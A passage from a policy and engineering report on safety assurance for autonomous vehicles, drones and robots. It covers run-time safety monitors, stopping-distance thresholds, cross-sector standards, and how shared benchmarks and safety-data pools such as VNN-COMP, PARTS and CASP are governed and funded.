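The gap between the limits has to leave enough room for the recovery, including all delays. ASTM leaves the calculation to the designer. For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, a simple version is to switch when

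d ≤ v·t + v²/(2a) + m

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, t the delay before braking starts, a the deceleration and m the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose the underwater vehicle travels at 1 metre per second, gets one distance reading per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and has to stay 3.5 metres away. Then the threshold is

1 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 5 metres

which matches the limit in the operator's requirement for slowing down near obstacles. The drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared. With the same delay and gap, its threshold is

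10 + 12.5 + 3.5 = 26 metres

If the builder left the limit at five metres, the drone would hit the obstacle half a second after crossing it, at full speed and possibly between two readings, even though the monitor's code would be working exactly as it did underwater. A sensor that took ten readings per second would partly make up for the higher speed by cutting the delay to 0.1 seconds and the threshold to 17 metres.

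The monitor also needs a distance reading that doesn't come only from the neural network. ASTM requires checks on all the data that the monitor uses, so the drone probably needs a separate range sensor, such as a laser scanner. Even a separate sensor may leave gaps. The golf cart had a laser scanner to cover the camera's blind spot, but in the indoor tests the scanner missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. To continue the test, Bloomfield and colleagues moved the obstacle to where the scanner could detect it.

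ASTM defines coverage in a way that makes such gaps explicit:

covered conditions = (conditions where a monitor works) ∩ (conditions where a recovery function works)

The designer has to make sure that the system operates only where both its monitor and its fallback work. Suppose a drone's monitor works along 95% of its route and the drone can land safely along 90%. The overlap could be as small as 85% of the route, and the operator needs a different route or another safeguard for the rest.

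Landing is a new problem for a builder moving from underwater robots to drones. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater inspection robot that returns to the surface if it has a fault or a low battery, and a firefighting drone that flies back to its starting point or lands immediately when its battery is critically low. A vehicle that floats can reach the surface without power if nothing is above it, but a drone that loses power falls on whatever is below.

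The next table marks a claim as failed if changing the operational design domain makes the claim false or meaningless. A claim that needs new evidence may still be true, but the underwater tests don't show that it is.

| Claim from the underwater assurance case | Result for the drone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor commands a switch whenever the distance reading is below the threshold | Survives | The logic is the same, if the code and computer are too |
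| The distance reading is accurate enough | Needs new evidence | The drone has a different range sensor |
| The battery reserve is enough for a recovery | Needs new evidence | The argument is the same, but landing uses a different amount of energy |
| The network detects obstacles | Fails | The network learned from sonar, not camera images |
| Five metres is enough room to stop | Fails | The drone needs 26 metres |
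| Surfacing puts the vehicle in a safe state | Fails | The drone has to land |

Run-time assurance can also let a company reuse a component without relying on its original assurance evidence. ASTM gives the example of automotive components used in aircraft, which may have mature software and a long service history, but whose makers can't show that they followed aviation's development rules. The safety claim then depends on the monitor and recovery function around the component. ASTM warns designers not to use this as an excuse for a poor component, and frequent false alarms would make the aircraft useless.

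The approach has already been transferred between different types of aircraft. Some US Air Force F-16 fighters have a system that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and then hands control back. In this system, the pilot is the part that nobody can fully assure. Engineers have adapted it to light aircraft and to drones of various sizes, which need very different thresholds from a fighter's.

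### What the standards accept in late 2026

UL 4600 is the most open to other sectors. It asks for a safety case, which can use many kinds of evidence, and gives long lists of points to consider. UL intends it to cover cars, mining and farm vehicles, and light drones, with later standards adapting it to particular products. But the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), had extensive lists only for light road vehicles. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A drone builder could follow the general method but would have to identify many of the drone's hazards independently.

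ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI that can support a safety claim. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) covers only systems in series-production road vehicles, so it wouldn't cover the drone.

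SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the main aviation standard for machine learning, which will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, leaving for later levels A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could cause a crash or very serious harm.

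EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", so underwater test results alone could not meet the requirement for an aerial drone.

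| Standard or rules | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles generally, with most detail on road vehicles | Third edition, from 2023 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in series-production road vehicles | Published in 2024, and marked for revision since February 2026 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft |
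| EASA's AI rules | European aviation | First proposal awaiting EASA's response to comments |

ISO's experts have also started a report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to actual automotive uses. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* dates it from June 2026. Manufacturers evidently want more than general principles even within one sector.

None of these standards accepts another sector's approval in place of its own evidence, but their writers do borrow ideas. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the aviation committee drew on both AMLAS and UL 4600.

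### What regulators want, and when they might get it

In September 2024, six British regulatory and safety bodies covering workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, the environment and aviation met researchers in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the bodies broadly agreed on the kinds of evidence they expect: hazard analysis, tests in simulation and the real world, and proof that a person can intervene effectively. Participants also wanted an assurance case to state its assumptions and cover fallback modes, and asked for tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, which fits well with run-time assurance.

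They also listed reusing robots beyond their original safety limits as a difficulty. The discussion groups identified different hazards in each setting. A railway robot might stray onto the track or meet trespassers, while a mapping error could cause a nuclear robot to miss part of an inspection. The drone group was particularly concerned about cybersecurity.

Abeywickrama and colleagues think the common ground could support a unified approach. That seems right for the headings of an assurance case, but sharing its contents has less support. They kept the regulators' answers anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the shipping and aviation bodies would accept the same evidence for a monitor.

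The roadmap that Farrell and colleagues published in June 2026 puts these goals in order:

| Period | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Benchmark case studies, standard terminology, scoring rubrics and evidence templates |
| 10 to 20 years | Languages for component contracts, automatic construction of monitors, reusable argument patterns and tools that work together |
| More than 20 years | Broad acceptance by regulators, systems that verify themselves, and certified systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules |

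Component contracts would help most in carrying evidence between sectors. A contract states what a component assumes and what it guarantees. The underwater monitor's contract might guarantee a 3.5-metre gap if the vehicle travels at no more than 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The drone's builder would see at once that the drone travels faster than the contract assumes. Engineers could write these contracts in ordinary English today, without waiting for a special language.

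The dates for the technical milestones look too cautious. AMLAS has offered reusable patterns since 2021, and NASA's Ogma and Copilot can already turn some written requirements into monitors. AI coding agents should also speed up tool development. Slow regulatory acceptance is more plausible, since the joint committee that SAE and EUROCAE set up in 2019 has yet to publish a standard after seven years, even for the less critical functions.

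### The case for each sector building its own

The drone example strongly supports the case for each sector building its own infrastructure. The claims that failed were the ones people's safety depends on: detecting obstacles, stopping in time and reaching a safe state. A regulator who relied on the underwater evidence would have approved a drone that couldn't stop in time. The builder could keep some code and a set of headings.

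General standards can also lack detail where engineers most need it. UL's general method didn't supply detailed lists for drones, and writing them requires people who know how drones fail. A sector that waits for a universal standard may get one that is too vague to use.

But separate work also has drawbacks. Bloomfield and colleagues found several standards covering the same topics for autonomous vehicles and robots, sometimes inconsistently. The aviation committee avoided some of that duplication by borrowing from AMLAS and UL 4600, and it could still set its own limits on what it would accept. The space and warehouse researchers gained nothing from separate monitoring programs, since each group could write its own requirements in the same program.

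Sectors have good reason to keep their own test data, thresholds and acceptance rules, but much less reason to build their own monitoring tools or argument outlines.

Even test data shouldn't always be grouped by sector. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS. If it loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. Its builders could probably learn more about navigating without GPS from the underwater vehicle's engineers than from a company that delivers parcels by air.

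## Choosing who maintains the infrastructure and who pays

If several sectors share a monitoring program or an outline for an assurance case, somebody has to maintain it, pay for it and settle disputes about it. Some institutions have kept shared resources going for years, even though users can benefit without contributing. These institutions differ widely in what they cost, who controls them and how they fail.

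### Volunteers whose sponsors pay for the computers

A committee of academics has run VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Its website lists 11 organisers for 2026, with separate chairs for evaluation, benchmarks, reports and papers. Universities and research grants pay for most of their time. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) lists DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme among its funders. The contest has lasted better than that programme's website.

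Sponsors pay for the rented computers used in VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, and they have changed over the years. A gift from the Lu Jin Family Foundation covered computing and cash prizes for the 2021 competition (Bak, Liu and Johnson, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). The French research institute CEA-List paid for computing in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and shared the bill with MathWorks in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues). In 2026 the sponsors were MathWorks and SafeIntelligence, a company that sells AI verification.

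Several of these sponsors have an interest in the results. CEA-List develops PyRAT, which came second in the year that CEA-List was the only computing sponsor. MathWorks sells MATLAB, which two of the tools need. There is no sign that either sponsor got favourable treatment, and anyone can rerun the public scoring scripts. But the contest has no income of its own, so its organisers would find it awkward to offend a sponsor that pays for its computing.

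The workload is also a strain. Ladner and colleagues published the 2026 report before they had descriptions of all the benchmarks. They mention the "high financial cost" of running every submission on Amazon's machines and want to make it easier to move the runs elsewhere.

### A government laboratory

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the US government's measurement laboratory. It has run yearly contests for text search systems since 1992, so a government laboratory can maintain a benchmark for decades. NIST's results are normally free to everyone, and it doesn't sell anything it measures.

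NIST's centre for testing advanced AI has been much less stable. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recently changed its name again. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's own director in charge.

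*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials say the government has also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people quoted in the story fear political interference, while others think a closer link to the president could bring in more money.

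Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts the centre's 2026 funding at up to $10 million. A bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

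The British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has a budget of roughly $80 million, about eight times CAISI's. It maintains Inspect, the open evaluation framework, which shows that a government body can maintain working software as well as write guidance.

### A third party that holds the data

MITRE runs PARTS, the carmakers' safety data partnership, which formed in 2018 and was modeled on aviation's ASIAS. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* states that the US Department of Transportation pays the whole cost, though this may change. Carmakers contribute data and staff time.

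NHTSA has one vote on the governing board, the same as each carmaker, and the board acts only when everyone agrees. MITRE (2025) adds that the Department of Transportation sees only combined results. These terms probably explain why competitors joined. Nine carmakers with about 80% of the US passenger vehicle market took part in the second study, and NHTSA lists 13 that have contributed over time, including Tesla.

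Unanimity becomes harder to reach as a partnership grows. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, ten members all accept it 60% of the time, and 14 members only 49%. A member can also leave, or block a study that might embarrass it. PARTS is much better suited to answering questions that interest every carmaker, such as whether automatic braking works, than to finding the worst braking system.

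### Membership fees and charitable money

ASAM, the industry body behind OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO, is a German non-profit association that has operated since 1998 and is funded mainly by membership fees. Member companies propose projects and send engineers to write the standards, with support from a small office. Anyone can download the two driving formats for free, so the members are funding a public good. Companies pay to influence formats that they would otherwise have to accept as others wrote them.

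That influence can lead to compromises that suit members better than outsiders. In 2022 ASAM released OpenSCENARIO 2.0, a new language for describing scenarios, but many companies had already built tools around the older XML format. ASAM now maintains both. A small laboratory that wants to use scenarios in both formats has to support both or find a converter.

The University of York's work on assurance depends on funding from a charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation. In 2018 the two began a £12 million programme that produced AMLAS, which anyone can use for free. A £10 million Centre for Assuring Autonomy followed in 2024. A foundation can fund slow work like this without demanding a product or a paper every year, and university researchers decide most of the technical content.

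Lloyd's Register Foundation is a charity, and its support for York will end unless its trustees renew it. York also can't require anyone to use its methods. The foundation owns Lloyd's Register, which sells inspection and certification services. That ownership gives the foundation useful knowledge of safety engineering, but also a commercial connection it should disclose whenever York's guidance affects what certifiers do.

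### A duty to take part

A regulator can make companies contribute data, as NHTSA does with its crash reporting order. The companies pay most of the cost. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 19,208 hours that NHTSA expects them to spend each year would cost about $1.9 million. The monthly mileage form suggested earlier would add about $160,000 across the industry.

NHTSA decides what to collect, subject to White House approval, and a new administration could narrow or cancel the order. Companies have to supply only what the order requires, so the reports still contain no mileage.

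The National Academies committee proposes a stronger arrangement, in which companies would have to report crashes and near misses that happen because a system misread its surroundings. An independent, publicly funded body for each sector would analyse the reports and regularly publish safety results. A panel of experts would then change the test scenarios to reflect recent failures, partly so that developers couldn't tune their systems to a fixed test.

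This would fix a problem with voluntary pools, where the company with the worst record has the most reason to stay out. It would probably need new legislation, though, and the body would need protection from the kind of disruption that has affected CAISI.

### Ostrom's rules for a shared pasture

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed shared resources themselves for centuries. Economists used to assume that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless the government takes control or somebody owns it privately. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule limited grazing and was easy to check.

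Ostrom identified eight principles that such arrangements tended to share. These principles apply to the parts of assurance infrastructure that can run out. For VNN-COMP, these are the organisers' time, the computing budget and the supply of unfamiliar problems. For PARTS, the main one is members' willingness to keep handing over data.

| Ostrom's principle | VNN-COMP | PARTS |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Weak: anyone may enter, and each entry uses more computing | Strong: members only, and only MITRE sees everyone's data |
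| Costs in line with benefits, and rules that suit local conditions | Weak: sponsors pay, however much computing a team uses | Mixed: carmakers give data and time, and taxpayers pay |
| Users help to change the rules | Tool teams vote on problems, but regulators and manufacturers don't | Every member has a vote |
| Monitoring by users or people answerable to them | Strong: results and scripts are public | MITRE handles the data, but outsiders can't check it |
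| Penalties that start small and increase | No: every wrong answer costs 150 points | Weak: a member can leave to avoid any penalty |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Public discussion, and a rerun of the disputed counterexample | Discussion until the board agrees |
| Authorities respect the users' right to organise | Yes | Yes: NHTSA has no special power on the board |
| Small groups within larger ones | Separate chairs within a contest that belongs to a larger conference | A board that sets the questions, and MITRE analysts who answer them |

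VNN-COMP could copy Törbel by linking what a team uses to what it contributes. For example, a team that enters more than ten benchmarks could maintain one of them or check another team's proposal. This would relieve the organisers of some work without a fee that might keep students out.

PARTS should still require unanimity to release a member's data but let a two-thirds majority choose what to study. Members would keep control of their confidential data, and a single company could no longer stop the others from investigating a shared hazard.

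Assurance differs from Ostrom's cases in who suffers from bad management. The villagers of Törbel would have borne most of the harm themselves if they had ruined the pasture, but when carmakers share safety data badly, much of the harm falls on pedestrians, who aren't members. An arrangement that satisfies all eight principles could therefore still benefit its members while hurting the public, so outsiders need seats on the board, or a regulator needs the power to intervene.

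### Competition law, lawsuits and capture

Competitors who meet to discuss safety can break competition law. From 2009 to 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. The European Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. A benchmark consortium could end up committing a similar violation if its members agreed not to exceed the pass mark.

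Sharing test problems or descriptions of hazards carries much less risk than sharing prices, launch dates or plans for future products. US companies long relied on a rule of thumb from health care guidance when sharing sensitive figures. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be over three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. The government withdrew the guidance in 2023, so it no longer offers legal protection, but it remains a sensible starting point. The pool of two robotaxi fleets described earlier would fall far short of this standard, since one fleet drove 99% of the miles.

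Confidentiality also matters because of lawsuits. If a developer shares a near miss and its vehicle later injures someone in the same way, the victim's lawyer can use the record to show that the developer knew about the danger. US law restricts what the FAA may disclose when airlines volunteer safety information. Driverless car developers would want similar protection for the near misses they share. A good law would protect the shared copy without letting a developer hide its original records from a court.

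MITRE (2025) tells PARTS members that nobody will use their data for competitive advantage. This promise covers how members and analysts behave, but a court order or a leak could still expose the records. A pool should therefore collect only what its studies need and delete company names as early as possible.

The organisation that publishes a test can also be sued. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval. A benchmark body reduces this risk if it publishes rankings and data but leaves the operator and regulator to decide whether a vehicle is safe.

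Infrastructure run by volunteers can still be captured, meaning that the companies being measured gain control of the measuring. In 1971 a new company, Hydrolevel, was selling a safety device for boilers. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chair of the relevant committee at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the committee's chairman arranged an official reply to an inquiry that made devices like Hydrolevel's appear unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although its leaders hadn't approved the scheme.

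VNN-COMP's organisers write the rules and also enter tools, which creates a potential conflict of interest. Their public discussions and scripts are a good safeguard, but a more formal body should also require organisers to declare their interests and stay out of rulings on their own tools or those of close rivals.

### What protein scientists managed to share

Protein scientists have built the kind of shared infrastructure that assurance engineers want. The Protein Data Bank, an open archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and related molecules, began in 1971 with seven structures and now has over 200,000, which anyone can use for any purpose. Government agencies fund its American branch, and partners in Europe and Asia share the work.

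Scientists deposit their structures partly because journals won't publish a new structure that hasn't been deposited. That rule solves the free-rider problem cheaply, since a researcher who keeps the data secret also gives up the credit. Determining a structure costs about $100,000 by a commonly used estimate, so redoing all 200,000 would cost $20 billion. That figure is a replacement cost and doesn't measure benefit, but it suggests how much work the archive makes available.

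The archive also supports CASP, a contest that has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. CASP (2026) describes the latest round. From May to August, the organisers found structures that laboratories were about to determine and gave each protein's chemical sequence to the predictors. Over 100 research centres submitted tens of thousands of predicted structures, and independent assessors compared them with the experimental results. Nobody could tune a method to the answers because they weren't public yet. PDBj's *Call for Targets*, from the archive's Japanese partner, asks laboratories to supply the contest with unpublished structures.

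CASP's repeated blind tests show how protein structure prediction has progressed. In 2018 predictors got the overall shape of most proteins right for the first time, in 2020 many predictions rivalled experiments in accuracy, and in 2022 predictions for groups of proteins improved greatly. The 2024 results suggested that progress had levelled off in some key areas, so the organisers knew where to look for harder problems.

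This cost surprisingly little. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* records an award of $638,990 for 2023. At that rate, each two-year contest costs about $1.3 million, or roughly $13,000 for each of 100 participating groups. The laboratories that determined the structures paid far more, but they would have done that work anyway.

CASP's funding was insecure despite its success. The recorded grant period ended in May 2025, a year before the next contest began. The contest still took place, and *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency, describes a Chinese team winning several categories at the meeting in Rome.

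A leading contestant that takes over as sponsor can lose interest once it has solved its own problem. Randolph (2026) explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company's protein prediction system had largely achieved what its developers wanted.

Car and drone makers don't have the same reasons to share data as protein scientists, who can publish a paper when they deposit a structure. A company that deposits a crash record may be sued over it. Journals can't pressure the company to share because it doesn't need anything from them, but a regulator could make data sharing a condition of a permit. Driving records may also be little help in assessing software released a year later, while protein structures stay useful for decades.

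The hardest part of CASP to copy is its supply of new answers to score predictions against. Laboratories determine protein structures anyway, but nobody routinely works out the correct behaviour for a thousand new traffic situations.

Blind prediction could still work for failure rates. Before a robotaxi company enters a city, it could give an independent body its predicted rate of injury crashes. Suppose it predicts 0.67 per million miles, close to Waymo's overall rate. If the prediction is right, there should be about 34 such crashes after 50 million miles, and chance would usually keep the count between 23 and 45. A count of 60 would show that the company had missed something in its simulations or safety arguments. After only 5 million miles, the expected count would be about three, too few to test the prediction well.

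### The network of institutes and its successors

*Assured Autonomy*, from the organisers of the 2020 workshops, proposes that research funders coordinate a network of institutes to connect disciplines, link universities with industry and government, and give the public objective information. A working group sponsored by a federal research programme and the Computing Research Association would design the network and campaign for it.

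No American network of that kind has emerged. Britain came closest with its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which began in 2020 with about £33 million for a central hub and separate research groups on subjects such as verification, security and regulation. But it was a fixed-term research programme and didn't become a permanent home for tools or data.

In March 2026 Vincent Carchidi, a defence industry analyst writing for the New Lines Institute, was still asking for a single institute. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, makes four recommendations to the US government:

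- Spend about $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, for safety-critical uses.
- Have CAISI convene a group to plan new ways of evaluating these systems.
- Have CAISI convene a second group to decide whether autonomous systems need readiness levels, like those the US military uses for new technology.
- Set up a National Science Foundation institute for one application of neuro-symbolic AI, with $80 million to $100 million over five years.

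Spending would start at $200 million and would need to grow by about 20% a year to reach the total. Carchidi answers the objection that neuro-symbolic AI is unproven by noting that neural networks also once seemed unlikely to succeed, and that private companies already spend heavily on ordinary machine learning. This is a reasonable case for funding some research that companies neglect.

His case for this method is weaker. He argues that a learned component must meet the error rates expected of conventional parts, because one unreliable part threatens the whole system. Engineers can often avoid this requirement with independent sensors and run-time monitors. Waymo's crash record also suggests that a vehicle with many learned components can be safer than human drivers on city streets, though it still sometimes needs human help.

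Very little of the $1.5 billion would go to shared infrastructure. The first CAISI group would consider whether researchers need new datasets, but nobody would receive money to maintain them. The plan also relies on a centre with an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent director. The proposal for readiness levels seems easier to carry out because it needs only a few meetings. However, a single level for a whole system could hide the differences between operating domains that an assurance case has to address.

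Current public funding has a similar bias towards new research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall US research funding is due to fall in 2027 despite the pledge. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new centre that will give more researchers access to computing. NIST has AI centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026), which are closer to assured autonomy than most of CAISI's work.

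Since 2023 the European Union and its member states have committed about €220 million to testing facilities for AI in manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. These facilities could host shared benchmarks for robots, but their funding is temporary. The SUNRISE project on scenario databases, which also had temporary funding, ended just as other organisations could begin to rely on its results.

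### What a small benchmark body would cost

Hosting a verifier benchmark permanently would cost far less than any of these programmes. VNN-COMP's rules give a good estimate of the computing needed. A tool that used its full time allowance would run for 132 hours on the regular track and about 36 on the six extended benchmarks, so 13 tools would need 2,184 hours. At Amazon's ordinary price for these machines, roughly $3 an hour, one complete run would cost at most about $6,600.

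The budget below covers four complete runs because teams need to test and correct their entries. The cost of a full-time employee, $200,000 a year including benefits and office costs, is an assumption, as are the last two items.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Two engineers to run evaluations and maintain the problems | $400,000 |
| Half-time director | $100,000 |
| Computing for four complete runs | $26,000 |
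| Ten new problem sets from outside experts | $100,000 |
| Independent audit and annual meeting | $60,000 |
| Total | $686,000 |

The total is close to CASP's 2023 award, which makes it more believable. CAISI's budget would pay for about 14 such bodies, and the first-year budget of Carchidi's programme would pay for about 290.

VNN-COMP's sponsors pay for computing, which accounts for only 4% of the contest's total cost. Its organisers and their universities supply most of the rest as unpaid work. A new sponsor would do more good by paying for an engineer than by buying more computer time.

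The body could take no more than 20% of its income, or about $137,000, from any one sponsor, so that it would need at least five sponsors and could survive losing one. It should also keep a year's budget in reserve, since CASP's grant shows that even a famous contest can run out of funding before the next round.

Benchmarks for software agents cost more because people have to attempt the tasks. At $100 an hour, the 9,600 hours of skilled work in the earlier example would cost $960,000, more than the budget above, and would keep the benchmark useful for about seven more months. A volunteer committee can't sustain this, so the money will probably have to come from governments or the AI companies, with an independent body controlling the spending.

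### Matching the institution to the resource

The table gives the most suitable arrangement for each kind of infrastructure, based on how these institutions have performed. Most arrangements combine two forms, because the organisation best able to pay is often a poor choice to control the results.

| Infrastructure | Who should run it | Who should pay | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier benchmarks | Academic committee with a small paid staff | Several sponsors, including a government | Organisers stay out of rulings on their own tools |
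| Open verifiers, monitors and proof checkers | Government laboratory or university centre | Long-term public grants, with contributions from industrial users | Public bug records and test problems with known answers |
| Scenario and file formats | Industry consortium | Members' fees | Free access, and votes for small users |
| Recorded data and scenario libraries | Independent archive | Public funds and the companies that use them | Irrevocable licences and numbered versions |
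| Crash and mileage records | Regulator | Companies bear the reporting cost, and taxpayers the analysis | Legal duty to report, with public data |
| Near-miss reports | Trusted third party separate from the regulator | Public funds | Protection for the people who report |
| Confidential fleet data | Trusted third party | Public funds, later shared with members | No single member can block a study |
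| Assurance argument patterns | University centre | Foundation or public grants | Review by engineers from several sectors |
| Evaluations of software agents | Government institute or independent non-profit | Governments and AI companies | Developers can't choose the tests or block the results |
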